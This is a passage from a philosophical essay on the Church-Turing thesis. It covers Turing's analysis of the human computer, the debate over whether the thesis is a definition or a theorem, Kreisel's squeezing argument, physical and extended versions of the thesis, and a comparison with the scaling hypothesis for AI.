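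The three definitions of the 1930s are much less alike than that, but they weren't fully independent. Church and Kleene worked together, Gödel lectured to their circle, and Kleene contributed to the form of general recursiveness that Church used. Turing worked the most independently. All of them assumed that calculation proceeds in distinct steps on finite expressions, so anything that assumption left out would be missing from every definition. The agreement is therefore very strong evidence that the class isn't an accident of notation, but weaker evidence that it contains everything calculable.

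### The missing counterexample

By early 1932 Church had almost convinced himself that the lambda calculus couldn't define even the predecessor function, which takes 5 to 4. Kleene found a definition while at the dentist's. He started from the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeated a step that drops the first number and adds a new one at the end, one larger than the previous last number. This gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on. After five steps the first number is 4, and in general after $n$ steps it is the predecessor of $n$ (Church's numbers began at 1, so he and Kleene let 1 be its own predecessor). Kleene then kept finding definitions for the calculable functions that he and Church thought of.

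Turing gave his own examples of numbers that a machine can compute. He showed that a machine can compute the limit of a sequence if there is a computable rule for how many terms are needed to reach a given accuracy. The series $4(1 - \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} - \cdots)$ has such a rule, so a machine can compute π. He also showed that machines can compute e and all real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients.

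Kleene surveyed the evidence in a 1952 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that every calculable function anyone had investigated was computable by a Turing machine, and that every known way of making new calculable functions out of old ones had a parallel way of making new machines out of old ones. The second observation is stronger evidence because it covers every function people could build with the known methods, not just the ones they had checked.

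Even so, both observations are about known methods. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, pointed out that "some genius" might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich noted in 2008 that Newton's mechanics had lasted far longer than the thesis before physicists found it lacking. The examples also aren't a random sample, since mathematicians mostly invent functions by combining operations they already know.

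Still, the Church-Turing thesis has lasted ninety years, whereas Ackermann's proof ruled out the earlier candidate five years after Skolem's paper. László Kalmár argued against the thesis in 1959 and Elliott Mendelson replied in 1963, but no challenge has changed the general view. A counterexample would make its discoverer famous, and logicians have known since the 1930s roughly what one would have to look like. The absence of one is therefore good evidence for the thesis, though it can't exclude Gandy's genius.

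### Turing's human computer

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) asked what a person can do when computing a number. He answered with a set of limits and gave reasons for most of them.

The person uses a finite number of different symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. The limit restricts the person very little, since a row of existing symbols can replace a new one, as the digits 1 and 7 do in 17.

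The person can also take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. In his other example, a reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, so recognizing the right number takes many small steps. For similar reasons, the person's attention can move only a limited distance in one step.

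The number of states of mind is also finite. If it were infinite, some states would be so similar that the person would confuse them. The person can also avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more down. They change at most one symbol at a time, and what they do next depends only on their state of mind and the symbols in view.

Within these limits, a finite table can describe everything the person might do. With $s$ states of mind, $k$ symbols and $B$ squares in view, there are at most $s \times k^B$ situations. For 50 states, ten symbols and three squares, that is 50 × 10³ = 50,000. A table with one line for each situation defines a machine that reads several squares at once, and an ordinary Turing machine can imitate it by reading the squares one at a time.

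"State of mind" is the vaguest item here, so Turing gave a version of the argument without it. A person can stop work at any point, forget all about it, and resume later if they leave a note explaining how to go on. Suppose they do only one step at each sitting. Each note must then contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper together determine what happens next, so the note replaces the state of mind.

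Unlike the lists of examples, this argument covers every method that respects the limits, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so Gandy's genius would have to break one of them. The limits still rest on intuition, as Turing acknowledged, and philosophers still disagree about whether the argument amounts to a proof. Gandy thought Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. His objection seems to count mainly against the idea that machines can do everything mathematicians do, because someone who follows fixed rules without insight isn't supposed to develop new ways of thinking.

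### Gödel's change of mind

Gödel was the most important early sceptic. When Church first suggested defining calculability as lambda-definability, Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a 1935 letter from Church to Kleene. Church replied that if Gödel would propose any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it.

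Gödel soon produced general recursiveness, and Church's side proved it equivalent to lambda-definability. But Gödel didn't think his definition settled the matter. He later wrote that in 1934 he had been "not at all convinced" that it covered every possible recursion.

Church's other arguments wouldn't have helped much. In one, he argued that every function whose values can be proved in a system of symbolic logic is recursive. For this he needed the rules of the logic to be recursive. He had good grounds for requiring them to be calculable, but he interpreted "calculable" as "recursive", which is close to what he was trying to establish. Turing avoided this gap in a similar argument by choosing a particular logic and describing a machine that finds everything provable in it.

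Turing's analysis of the human computer convinced Gödel, who later called it correct "beyond any doubt" and said that logicians had not seen the concept of a mechanical procedure clearly before Turing. Church also acknowledged that Turing's definition had an advantage over his own, because its connection with the ordinary idea of calculation was "evident immediately". In 1948 Turing wrote that logicians agreed his definition was correct.

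Kleene wrote that it "seems" Gödel accepted the thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Martin Davis, another logician, told Kleene in 1979 that Kleene's own results on general recursive functions, including an equivalence proof, had probably helped persuade Gödel too. The equivalences most likely became persuasive once Turing had given an independent argument for one of the definitions, because if that definition is right, so are the others.

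### Usefulness in proofs

The thesis also let logicians prove that certain methods don't exist. A logician can show that a method exists by describing it, but showing that none exists requires an exact account of everything that would count as a method.

Turing answered Hilbert and Ackermann's problem by constructing, for any machine, a formula of logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines ever print a 0, which he had already shown no machine can do. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that they expected a systematic, computational treatment of logical formulas to be possible, but they removed that sentence from their 1938 edition.

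Gödel's incompleteness theorem originally showed that one particular system of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. He used Turing's definition to extend the theorem to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it. In May 1936 Church sent Kleene a postcard saying he hoped for unsolvable problems "not on their face specially related to logic". From 1947, Post, Markov and others found such problems in algebra, topology and analysis.

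This usefulness helps explain why mathematicians adopted the thesis, but on its own it is a poor reason to think the thesis is true. A definition that is too narrow also makes impossibility proofs easier. If logicians had settled on the primitive recursive functions as their definition of calculability, they could have wrongly concluded that no method calculates Ackermann's function, which anyone can calculate with the three rules above.

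Heavy use does test the thesis, however. Mathematicians routinely describe a method in words and assume that some Turing machine can carry it out, and a sceptic can check any such case by trying to write out the machine's table. The problems that no Turing machine can solve offer another test, since a rule-based method that worked on every case of even one of them would refute the thesis.

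## Whether the Church-Turing thesis is a definition, a theorem or a claim about the world

Logicians who accept the Church-Turing thesis disagree about what kind of statement it is. Some regard it as a definition, adopted because it is useful. Others regard it as a hypothesis that new evidence could overturn, and still others as a theorem that somebody has already proved. The distinction matters because evidence that bears on a hypothesis may be irrelevant to a definition. Physicists and computer scientists also use the same name for claims about machines, though Church and Turing never made those claims.

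### A definition

In a 1936 paper, Church proposed to "define" the effectively calculable functions of positive integers as the recursive ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later described this general procedure, which he called explication, as replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that is similar, fairly simple and more useful for stating general laws. Zoologists did this when they replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a more useful grouping that excludes them. They weren't correcting a mistake about what the old word meant. If the thesis is an explication, it needs no proof, because an explication can be good or bad but not true or false.

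This explains how mathematicians could start using the definition. But Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a method in the ordinary sense. If Turing only gave the word "method" a new meaning, he answered a different question, and people could reasonably keep looking for the kind of method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted.

Church's own defence has the same problem. *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) quotes his answer to Post's complaint that the definition hid a hypothesis. Church wrote that defining effectiveness by what a finite machine can compute "would seem an adequate representation of the ordinary notion", but a definition cannot settle whether the representation is adequate.

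### A hypothesis about human beings

Post thought that Church and others had made a discovery about the limits of "Homo Sapiens", and that supporting it called for psychological analysis of how people calculate, not mathematical proof. On this view the thesis is something like a law of nature, which fits how people argue for it. They cite the long absence of a counterexample as evidence, which a definition would not need. Turing also appealed to facts about people, such as their inability to tell two long rows of 9s apart at a glance.

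The Church-Turing thesis would be an odd law of nature, because it is about a person with unlimited time and paper, and no such person exists. Suppose a woman could look at the table of any Turing machine and say immediately whether the machine would ever stop, and she had been right a million times. She still wouldn't have refuted the thesis, which covers only methods that need no insight. A Turing machine could also match her record, since some machine has the same million answers stored in its table. To refute the thesis, she would have to write down rules that anyone could follow, and someone would have to prove that the rules work in every case. So the decisive evidence would be partly mathematical, even if the thesis is about people.

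In *Proof of Church's Thesis*, Casares (2012) tries to complete Post's programme by deducing the thesis from the assumption that human calculating ability is that of a universal Turing machine with a finite tape. This assumption is nearly the same as the thesis, so anyone who doubted the thesis would presumably doubt the assumption too.

### A theorem

Kleene held that nobody could prove the thesis because calculability is a vague, intuitive notion. Elliott Mendelson replied in 1990 that this vagueness doesn't rule out a proof, because mathematicians already accept a proof of one half of the thesis, that whatever a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable. Mendelson called that argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", even though it involves the same vague notion.

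He was right that vagueness alone doesn't rule out a proof, though some philosophers won't call even the argument for the easy half a proof. To prove the easy half, we only need to recognise one kind of method as calculation. The other half is harder because its proof requires some property that every possible method has.

Gödel suggested in the 1930s that logicians might state the generally accepted properties of calculability as axioms and see what followed. Several have now done this. Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's analysis of the human computer into four axioms, and Gandy had earlier published four principles for machines. Dershowitz and Gurevich use these four postulates:

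| Postulate | What it requires | Something it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential time | An algorithm goes through separate states, and each state has at most one next state. | Tossing a coin to choose the next step |
| Abstract state | A state consists of objects and a fixed, finite set of named operations on them, and nothing else about the objects matters. | A step that depends on an unrecorded detail, such as the thickness of the paper |
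| Bounded exploration | The values of a fixed, finite list of expressions determine what changes at each step. | Checking every whole number in one step |
| Arithmetical state | The algorithm starts with only its inputs and elementary arithmetic. | A ready-made table of which Turing machines stop |

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers satisfies all four. It replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with $b$ and the remainder from dividing $a$ by $b$, and it stops when the second number is 0. Starting from (48, 18), it produces (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. However large the numbers are, the next step depends only on $b$, the remainder, and whether $b$ is 0.

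The proof has two main stages. The first uses an earlier theorem of Gurevich's about any process that satisfies the first three postulates. The next step of such a process depends only on which expressions on its finite list have equal values. There are finitely many patterns of equality, so a finite list of commands of the form "if these are equal and those are not, change this value to that one" can reproduce the process step by step.

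The second stage uses the fourth postulate, under which the process starts with nothing beyond elementary arithmetic. An ordinary program can therefore store the current values and carry out the commands. Such programs compute only partial recursive functions, so every numerical function computed by a process that satisfies the postulates is partial recursive, and a Turing machine can compute it.

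The dispute is about the postulates, since few people would question the deduction. Peter Shor, who discovered the best-known quantum algorithm, objected that the postulates cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation. He called them "actually false in the real world", though he thought the thesis itself was probably true. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, answers that he and Dershowitz were proving the original thesis, about algorithms as people understood them in the 1930s. That seems a fair answer, because Church and Turing weren't writing about quantum devices.

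A different objection is harder to answer. The theorem is about processes that satisfy four postulates and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, doesn't mention effective calculability. It supports the thesis only for someone who already believes that every effective method satisfies the postulates, and that belief is another unproved thesis of much the same kind.

Dershowitz and Gurevich largely accept this. They write that anyone who believes in a calculable function that isn't recursive must now reject at least one postulate, and that the "continual verification" Post wanted can proceed one postulate at a time. This is progress, because a critic can examine a single postulate more easily than the whole thesis. Gödel's worry about a mind that keeps developing, for example, becomes a worry about bounded exploration, since such a mind might have no fixed list of expressions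 that determines its next step.

Saul Kripke gave another argument, which he set out in full in 2013. He treated a computation as a special kind of deduction, with the instructions and inputs as premises. For example, if the instructions are to put 2 in a storage location and then add 3 to what is there, it follows that the location ends up holding 5. If every such deduction can be expressed in first-order logic, the standard formal system for reasoning with "all" and "some", then Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of each result, and a Turing machine can find it by searching through all the formal proofs.

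This moves the doubt to the supposition about first-order logic. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, acknowledged that he needed a further thesis to cover all likely future cases, though he said all contemporary logicians believe it. He also doubted that Turing had proved a theorem about human computers, because he couldn't see how the argument would meet modern standards of rigour.

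### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Georg Kreisel found a way to prove something about an informal notion without fully defining it. He places the notion between two exact ones and then proves that those two coincide. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) treats this as one form of Kreisel's wider method, which draws precise consequences from what people already understand about an informal notion.

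Kreisel's model case, from 1967, was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words refer to. For arguments in first-order logic, the squeeze goes like this:

1. If someone can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard formal rules, the argument is valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
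2. If the argument is valid, no mathematical structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, because such a structure would be a counterexample.
3. If no structure does this, someone can derive the conclusion by the formal rules. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

$N$ is the class of arguments with a formal derivation, $I$ is the class of informally valid arguments, and $W$ is the class of those with no counterexample among mathematical structures. The first two steps give $N \subseteq I \subseteq W$, where $\subseteq$ means that everything in the first class is also in the second. The third gives $W \subseteq N$, so all three classes must be the same, even though nobody has defined $I$ exactly.

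*Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith 2010) argues that the same method gives an informal proof of the Church-Turing thesis, though Smith admits that few share this view. The narrow class $N$ contains the functions that Turing machines compute, and the informal class $I$ contains the effectively calculable ones. The wide class $W$ contains the functions computed by machines that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described in the 1950s. These machines work on a network of linked cells and can change the links, but each step affects only a limited part of the network. Mathematicians have proved that Turing machines can compute every function in $W$, so if $W$ also contains every effectively calculable function, the three classes are the same.

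The squeezing argument improves on asserting the thesis outright, because it is easier to believe that a flexible network can represent any calculation than that a paper tape can. But the upper bound is much less secure than it was for validity. Dershowitz and Gurevich say that an algorithm needn't fit the constraints Kolmogorov placed on his machines' states, and someone who suspects that there is an unknown kind of calculation will doubt that it fits them.

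In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2016) objects to calling any squeeze a mathematical proof. He argues that only the reasoning about the exact classes is mathematics, and that linking them to the informal concept takes a different kind of judgement. Smith could accept most of this, since he claims only an informal proof. Smith also stresses that the thesis requires two descriptions to pick out the same functions, not to have the same meaning. For example, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" differ in meaning but pick out the same triangles.

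Chow seems right about where the mathematics stops. There is a theorem that if calculation has certain features, the Church-Turing thesis is true. The claim that calculation has those features is a judgement, but a well-supported one. Kreisel himself, according to *Human-Effective Computability*, considered Turing's analysis a particularly successful exercise in informal rigour. People who argue over the word "theorem" are mostly arguing over whether to count that judgement as part of the proof.

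### Open texture

A squeezing argument assumes that the informal notion already picks out a definite class. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) defends this assumption for calculability. He says that people learn the concept from a rough explanation and a few examples, but that it still appears to apply to an entirely determinate set of functions.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt such claims. He argued that most everyday concepts have "open texture", meaning that the rules for using a word don't cover every situation that might arise. If an animal looked like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, people might know all the facts about it and still not know whether to call it a cat, because the word's past use wouldn't settle the question.

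Stewart Shapiro applied this idea to computability. He argued that the notion wasn't sharp before the 1930s and that the work of Turing and the others helped to sharpen it. Logicians now count a method as computing a function even if it would take longer than the age of the universe. They also count an open-ended search if it is certain to end, even if nobody knows in advance how long it will take. Earlier usage of "calculable" may not have settled either case. On this view, logicians partly discovered that the thesis is true and partly made it true by deciding what to idealise away.

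In a manuscript, Turing compared the term "systematic method" with "vegetable". He said people understand "vegetable" well enough until they talk to greengrocers or microbiologists, or have to classify rhubarb, coal gas or a virus. To prove that no systematic method exists, he wrote, one must be able to say of any proposed method "whether it is allowable or not". In 1954 he described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition", and said that propaganda suited it better than proof.

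Gödel took the opposite view, that the concept had been precise all along. He said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could decide on a different concept. It is hard to think of evidence that would settle this, since both views predict that logicians would end up agreeing. But Shapiro's view better explains the early uncertainty, and it doesn't require believing that the word had a precise meaning no speaker could state.

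Open texture also helps explain why the argument has started again over the word "algorithm". Computer scientists now apply the word to parallel, quantum and learning systems, and Gurevich expects the list to keep growing, much as mathematicians kept adding new kinds of number. He imagines Google Translate running forever, with a unique label on every request. A Turing machine that gave all the same translations would have to contain information about slang that doesn't exist yet. Gurevich thinks people will increasingly accept such functions as effectively computable, and concludes that the Church-Turing thesis can't be true if it covers every kind of algorithm.

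This isn't a counterexample to the thesis of 1936. On any given day, the translation program is an ordinary program that a Turing machine could run. The unpredictability comes from the people who change the language and the engineers who update the software, none of whom follow a fixed set of rules. Gurevich also calls the idea of the service running forever absurd, so the wider thesis may be meaningless rather than false.

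### What a physical machine can compute

Gandy pointed out in 1980 that Turing's argument is about people, and that a machine might not have a person's limitations. He gave the name Thesis M to the separate claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can.

Logic alone doesn't guarantee Thesis M. Imagine a Turing machine that takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in two minutes, because

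$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 2$$

Such a machine could find out whether any given ordinary Turing machine ever stops. It writes 0 on a square reserved for the answer and then imitates the other machine. If the other machine stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two minutes, the answer is on the tape. The description contains no contradiction, so whether anyone could build the machine depends on physics.

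Gandy's four principles are partly physical. They assume that a machine's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size, that signals have a maximum speed, and that each part changes only in response to its surroundings. He proved that any device that obeys them, including one with many parts working at once, can compute only what a Turing machine can. He also noted that the conclusion fails in Newton's physics, because signals there can travel at any speed, and that his argument doesn't cover analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously.

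Proposals for hypercomputers, machines that compute more than a Turing machine can, generally exploit a gap of this kind. István Németi and his colleagues describe a computer that uses the slowing of time by gravity so that, roughly, the machine has endless time to work while its user waits a finite time. They say the design doesn't conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might even build it one day. But the machine would have to run forever without breaking down, so for now the design is better evidence of a gap in Gandy's argument than of a practical possibility.

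In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader principle, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He realised that a Turing machine cannot do this, because it works in discrete steps and classical physics is continuous, so he proposed a universal quantum computer instead. A later version of the principle requires only that a Turing machine can simulate every finite system to any desired accuracy.

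It is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from a computable state and evolve in a way that no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether that starting state is physically possible. More recently, Toby Cubitt and colleagues showed that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain class of quantum models, whether there is a gap between its two lowest energy levels, though Cubitt describes the models as somewhat artificial.

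An experiment alone could hardly settle the matter. If a box answered questions about which Turing machines halt, any finite record of its answers would fit some Turing machine, just as the woman's million correct answers would. People would have reason to believe that the box did more than any Turing machine could only if they had a well-tested physical theory of how it worked.

### What a computation costs

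The extended Church-Turing thesis is about efficiency. In Andrew Yao's 2003 formulation, if a device computes a function in time $T(n)$ for inputs of size $n$, a Turing machine can compute it in time $(T(n))^k$, for some fixed $k$ that depends on the problem. A common variant allows the Turing machine to make random choices.

Suppose a device needs $n^2$ steps and $k$ is 3, so a Turing machine needs $n^6$. For an input of size 100, that is 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the Turing machine needed $2^n$ steps instead, it would take about 40 trillion years. The extended thesis allows the first kind of slowdown but rules out the second.

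Quantum computers may break this rule, but they don't contradict the original thesis, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer by tracking the numbers that describe its state. The simulation quickly becomes impractical because each additional quantum bit, or qubit, doubles how many numbers the machine must track, and 50 qubits already need about 10¹⁵.

The main evidence against the extended thesis is Shor's 1994 algorithm, which would let a large quantum computer factor a whole number in a time that grows only as a power of the number's length. The best known methods for ordinary computers take far longer on large numbers. The algorithm refutes the extended thesis only if engineers can build quantum computers that keep working as they grow, and if there is no undiscovered fast method for ordinary computers. A proof that no such method exists would also establish P ≠ NP, the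 conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Experiments mainly test the engineering. In 2019 Google announced that a 53-qubit chip had completed a task in 200 seconds that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In October 2025 Google reported that its newer Willow chip had performed a physics calculation about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer using the best known method. Such results make the extended thesis less likely, and it is probably false. But the thesis is about how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so a large advantage at one size can't refute it without some argument about larger sizes.

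Because these claims share a name, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1980 that the agreement between the definitions of Turing, Church, Post and others showed that all attempts to formulate general notions of mechanism lead to the same class of functions. Those definitions tried to capture what a person can calculate by rule, so their agreement is little evidence about what a machine near a black hole could do. Similarly, a quantum computer that factored very large numbers would be evidence against the extended thesis but would not affect the thesis of 1936. Testing the physical claim requires physics, and settling the extended thesis requires working quantum computers and difficult mathematics. None of this would help much with the original question of what it takes to follow a rule.

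## Where the two claims are alike and where they differ

Logicians came to trust the Church-Turing thesis partly because separate definitions of computability agreed, nobody found a counterexample and the thesis worked in practice. People who expect scaling to succeed give similar reasons, but these are weaker for scaling. Scaling also has no counterpart to Turing's analysis of a person calculating, the argument that finally convinced Gödel.

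### Similar curves and missing counterexamples

The three definitions of the 1930s define the same functions. The closest parallel in scaling is that quite different neural networks produce curves of the same shape. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better architectures lowered the error but left the slope roughly unchanged, so the curve's shape probably doesn't depend on one particular design.

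This agreement is much looser than the logicians' proof that their definitions agree on every function, because the curves only look alike over the range people have tried. Kreisel's worry about a systematic error applies here too. Nearly all these networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, from data that people produced or selected. If intelligence needs something this process can't supply, the curves could all keep falling while every model still lacked it.

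The absence of a counterexample supports the loss claim in the same way it supports the Church-Turing thesis, because both are about all cases. It does little for the sufficiency claim, which is only that some recipe will work at some scale. Defenders of that claim instead have a record of sceptics being wrong about particular tasks. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, suggests that scaling may not have reached its limits yet, or that a model can learn something like a picture of the world from text alone. The record is a bit like Kleene's early success in defining functions in the lambda calculus. It is encouraging, but it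 consists of the cases people happened to try.

Both claims also serve as working rules. Mathematicians rely on the Church-Turing thesis whenever they describe a method only in words. A developer relies on the loss claim in the same way when fitting a curve to small training runs before paying for a large one, and the large run then tests the assumption. But a company can profit from lower loss even if no model ever reaches human level, so the developer's success is not evidence for sufficiency.

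The scaling hypothesis has also changed while people were testing it. In 2020 "scale" mostly meant bigger pretraining runs, but it now covers other methods too. A claim about engineering can reasonably change with the engineering, but successes of the newer methods then get counted as evidence for a hypothesis that was originally about the older ones. The Church-Turing thesis has not changed in this way. Turing machines compute the same functions they did in 1936, and although computer scientists have since stretched the word "algorithm", anyone who does so is proposing a new thesis.

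### Cost

The Church-Turing thesis ignores the resources a computation needs, and the sufficiency claim would be almost trivial if it ignored them too. If human thinking is computable, some program does everything a person can do by thinking, and a search through all programs in order of length would eventually reach it. People want to know whether a known method can find such a program with chips and data that somebody can buy.

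The extended thesis is therefore a closer match, since it is about how much slower one machine is than another. Even so, it is far too generous. It treats any polynomial slowdown as acceptable, and learning theorists similarly call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial in 1 divided by the error. In Branwen's extrapolation from GPT-3, halving the error took about 2.2 million times the compute. Since 2²¹ is about 2.1 million, that amounts to

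$$\text{compute} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^{21}$$

This is a polynomial, so the method is efficient by the theorist's standard, but a company that had to pay for two million times the compute would not call it efficient.

Theoretical limits can be just as far from practice. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has nothing practical to teach about the bounds on AI, because its results mainly describe how fully general solutions behave in the limit. "Nothing" is too strong, since the security of most encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard in practice as well. But a developer needs a model that does well on problems of the kind and size that actually come up, and worst-case theorems rarely settle whether a model can do that.

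### A squeezing argument for intelligence

Turing started from a clerk doing sums on squared paper, asked what limits the clerk, and defined a machine from the answers. Nobody has done this for intelligence. Church and Gödel disagreed about whether a definition covered all of calculation, but neither would have disputed that a clerk adding two numbers was calculating. With intelligence, people disagree even about the examples. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers and two other researchers conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, published in 2026, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij says companies won't even get close to human-level cognition, however much they spend on training.

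Kreisel's squeezing argument was designed for notions that nobody has fully defined, so it is worth trying here. It needs an exact notion on each side of intelligence. The best-known candidate for one of them is a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

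$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments a computer could simulate. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, which is between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

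Let $I$ be the class of systems with at least human-level intelligence. Let $N$ be the narrow class of systems that pass a long list of hard tests, and let $W$ be the wide class of systems whose Legg-Hutter score is at least an average person's. The argument requires $N \subseteq I \subseteq W$ and a theorem that $W \subseteq N$.

Each part fails. A lookup table with the answers to every test on the list would be in $N$, but few people would call it intelligent. So $N \subseteq I$ is false, or at least anyone who doubts that exams measure intelligence will reject it.

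The step from $I$ to $W$ is no better. Legg and Hutter's score gives most of its weight to environments with very short programs, which are mostly simple patterns of signals. A machine could match people at science, conversation and everything else they care about, but fall outside $W$ because it did slightly worse than they do on these patterns. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure $K$. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can give any computable agent nearly the best possible score, or nearly the worst. Calculability doesn't have this problem, because every universal machine computes the same functions.

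As for $W \subseteq N$, there is no theorem, and there is good reason to think that none exists. If a realistic test of medical knowledge takes at least a thousand bits to describe, failing it costs an agent at most $2^{-1000}$ of a point. An agent could fail every such test and still have an excellent score. (Nobody could calculate the score exactly anyway, since no program can work out $K$ for every environment.)

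Someone could repair the measure by replacing $E$ with environments that resemble human work and choosing sensible weights. The result would be a score on a chosen set of tasks, and whether a high score amounts to intelligence would still be an open question.

### Existing and being learnable

People sometimes cite theorems about what neural networks or ideal predictors can do in principle as reasons to expect scaling to work. The most familiar are the universal approximation theorems, which show that for any continuous function on a bounded range, and any margin of error, there is a network that stays within that margin everywhere. One crude way to build it is to divide the range into small regions and give the network a bump for each, as high as the function is there, which is basically a lookup table. A 100-bit input may have 2¹⁰⁰ cases to cover, or about 10³⁰, so the network may be far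 too big to build.

Even when a small network can represent a rule, training may not find it. Suppose there are 100 switches and a lamp, and somebody has secretly chosen 50 of the switches. The lamp lights when an odd number of the chosen switches are on. A small network can represent this rule. But ordinary training improves a guess gradually, and here a nearly correct guess is no better than a bad one. A guess that is wrong about a single switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time. So the network learns almost nothing, whereas a student who knows some algebra can treat each observation as an equation and find the rule from slightly more than 100 of them.

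Turing-completeness is another property that is easy to overrate. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough memory. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post, argues that a system just short of Turing-completeness is much less capable than one that has it, and that perhaps general intelligence is all or nothing in the same way. A commenter replied that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, is Turing-complete. If general intelligence is like that, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold, and the important differences are between systems above it. This seems right, since a pocket calculator with enough memory and a few extra instructions could carry out the same computations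 as a data centre but would be less useful.

Solomonoff induction is an ideal way to predict a sequence. It takes every program that would have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and combines their predictions. If the data come from a computable process, the combined predictions eventually become as good as possible. No computer can carry it out, however. A program can approach the right weights from below, but it can't compute how close it is. For this reason, Cole Wyeth doesn't count Solomonoff induction as an algorithm in the essay *Paradigms for computation*.

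Wyeth also discusses a theorem of Legg's, which implies that an algorithm must itself be complex to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A language model starts from a fairly simple training method but becomes very complex by absorbing an enormous amount of data, so the theorem is no obstacle once the model is trained. If Wyeth is right, this is an argument in favour of scale, because it gives a reason why a simple learner would need so much data, but it doesn't show that the available data are enough.

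### Guerzhoy's five kinds of sceptical argument

Sceptics about language models have the opposite task, which is to show that something stands in the way. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments by what they say the obstacle is. The examples in this table are his:

| Kind of argument | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No Turing machine can produce language at a human level. | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
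| Complexity | A machine could do it, but not in a practical amount of time. | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
| Learnability | An efficient program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. | Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack the model of the world they need |
| Representation | A language model can't contain the necessary program. | The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" |
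| Category error | Producing human language isn't computation in the first place. | Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning |

The parrot argument shows how the sorting works. Guerzhoy reads it as comparing language models with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two arbitrary whole numbers, because some numbers are too long to fit within that fixed number of words. If language models had the same limit, more training wouldn't remove it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a limit of this kind in 1969 for networks with a single layer, but it doesn't apply to networks with several layers.

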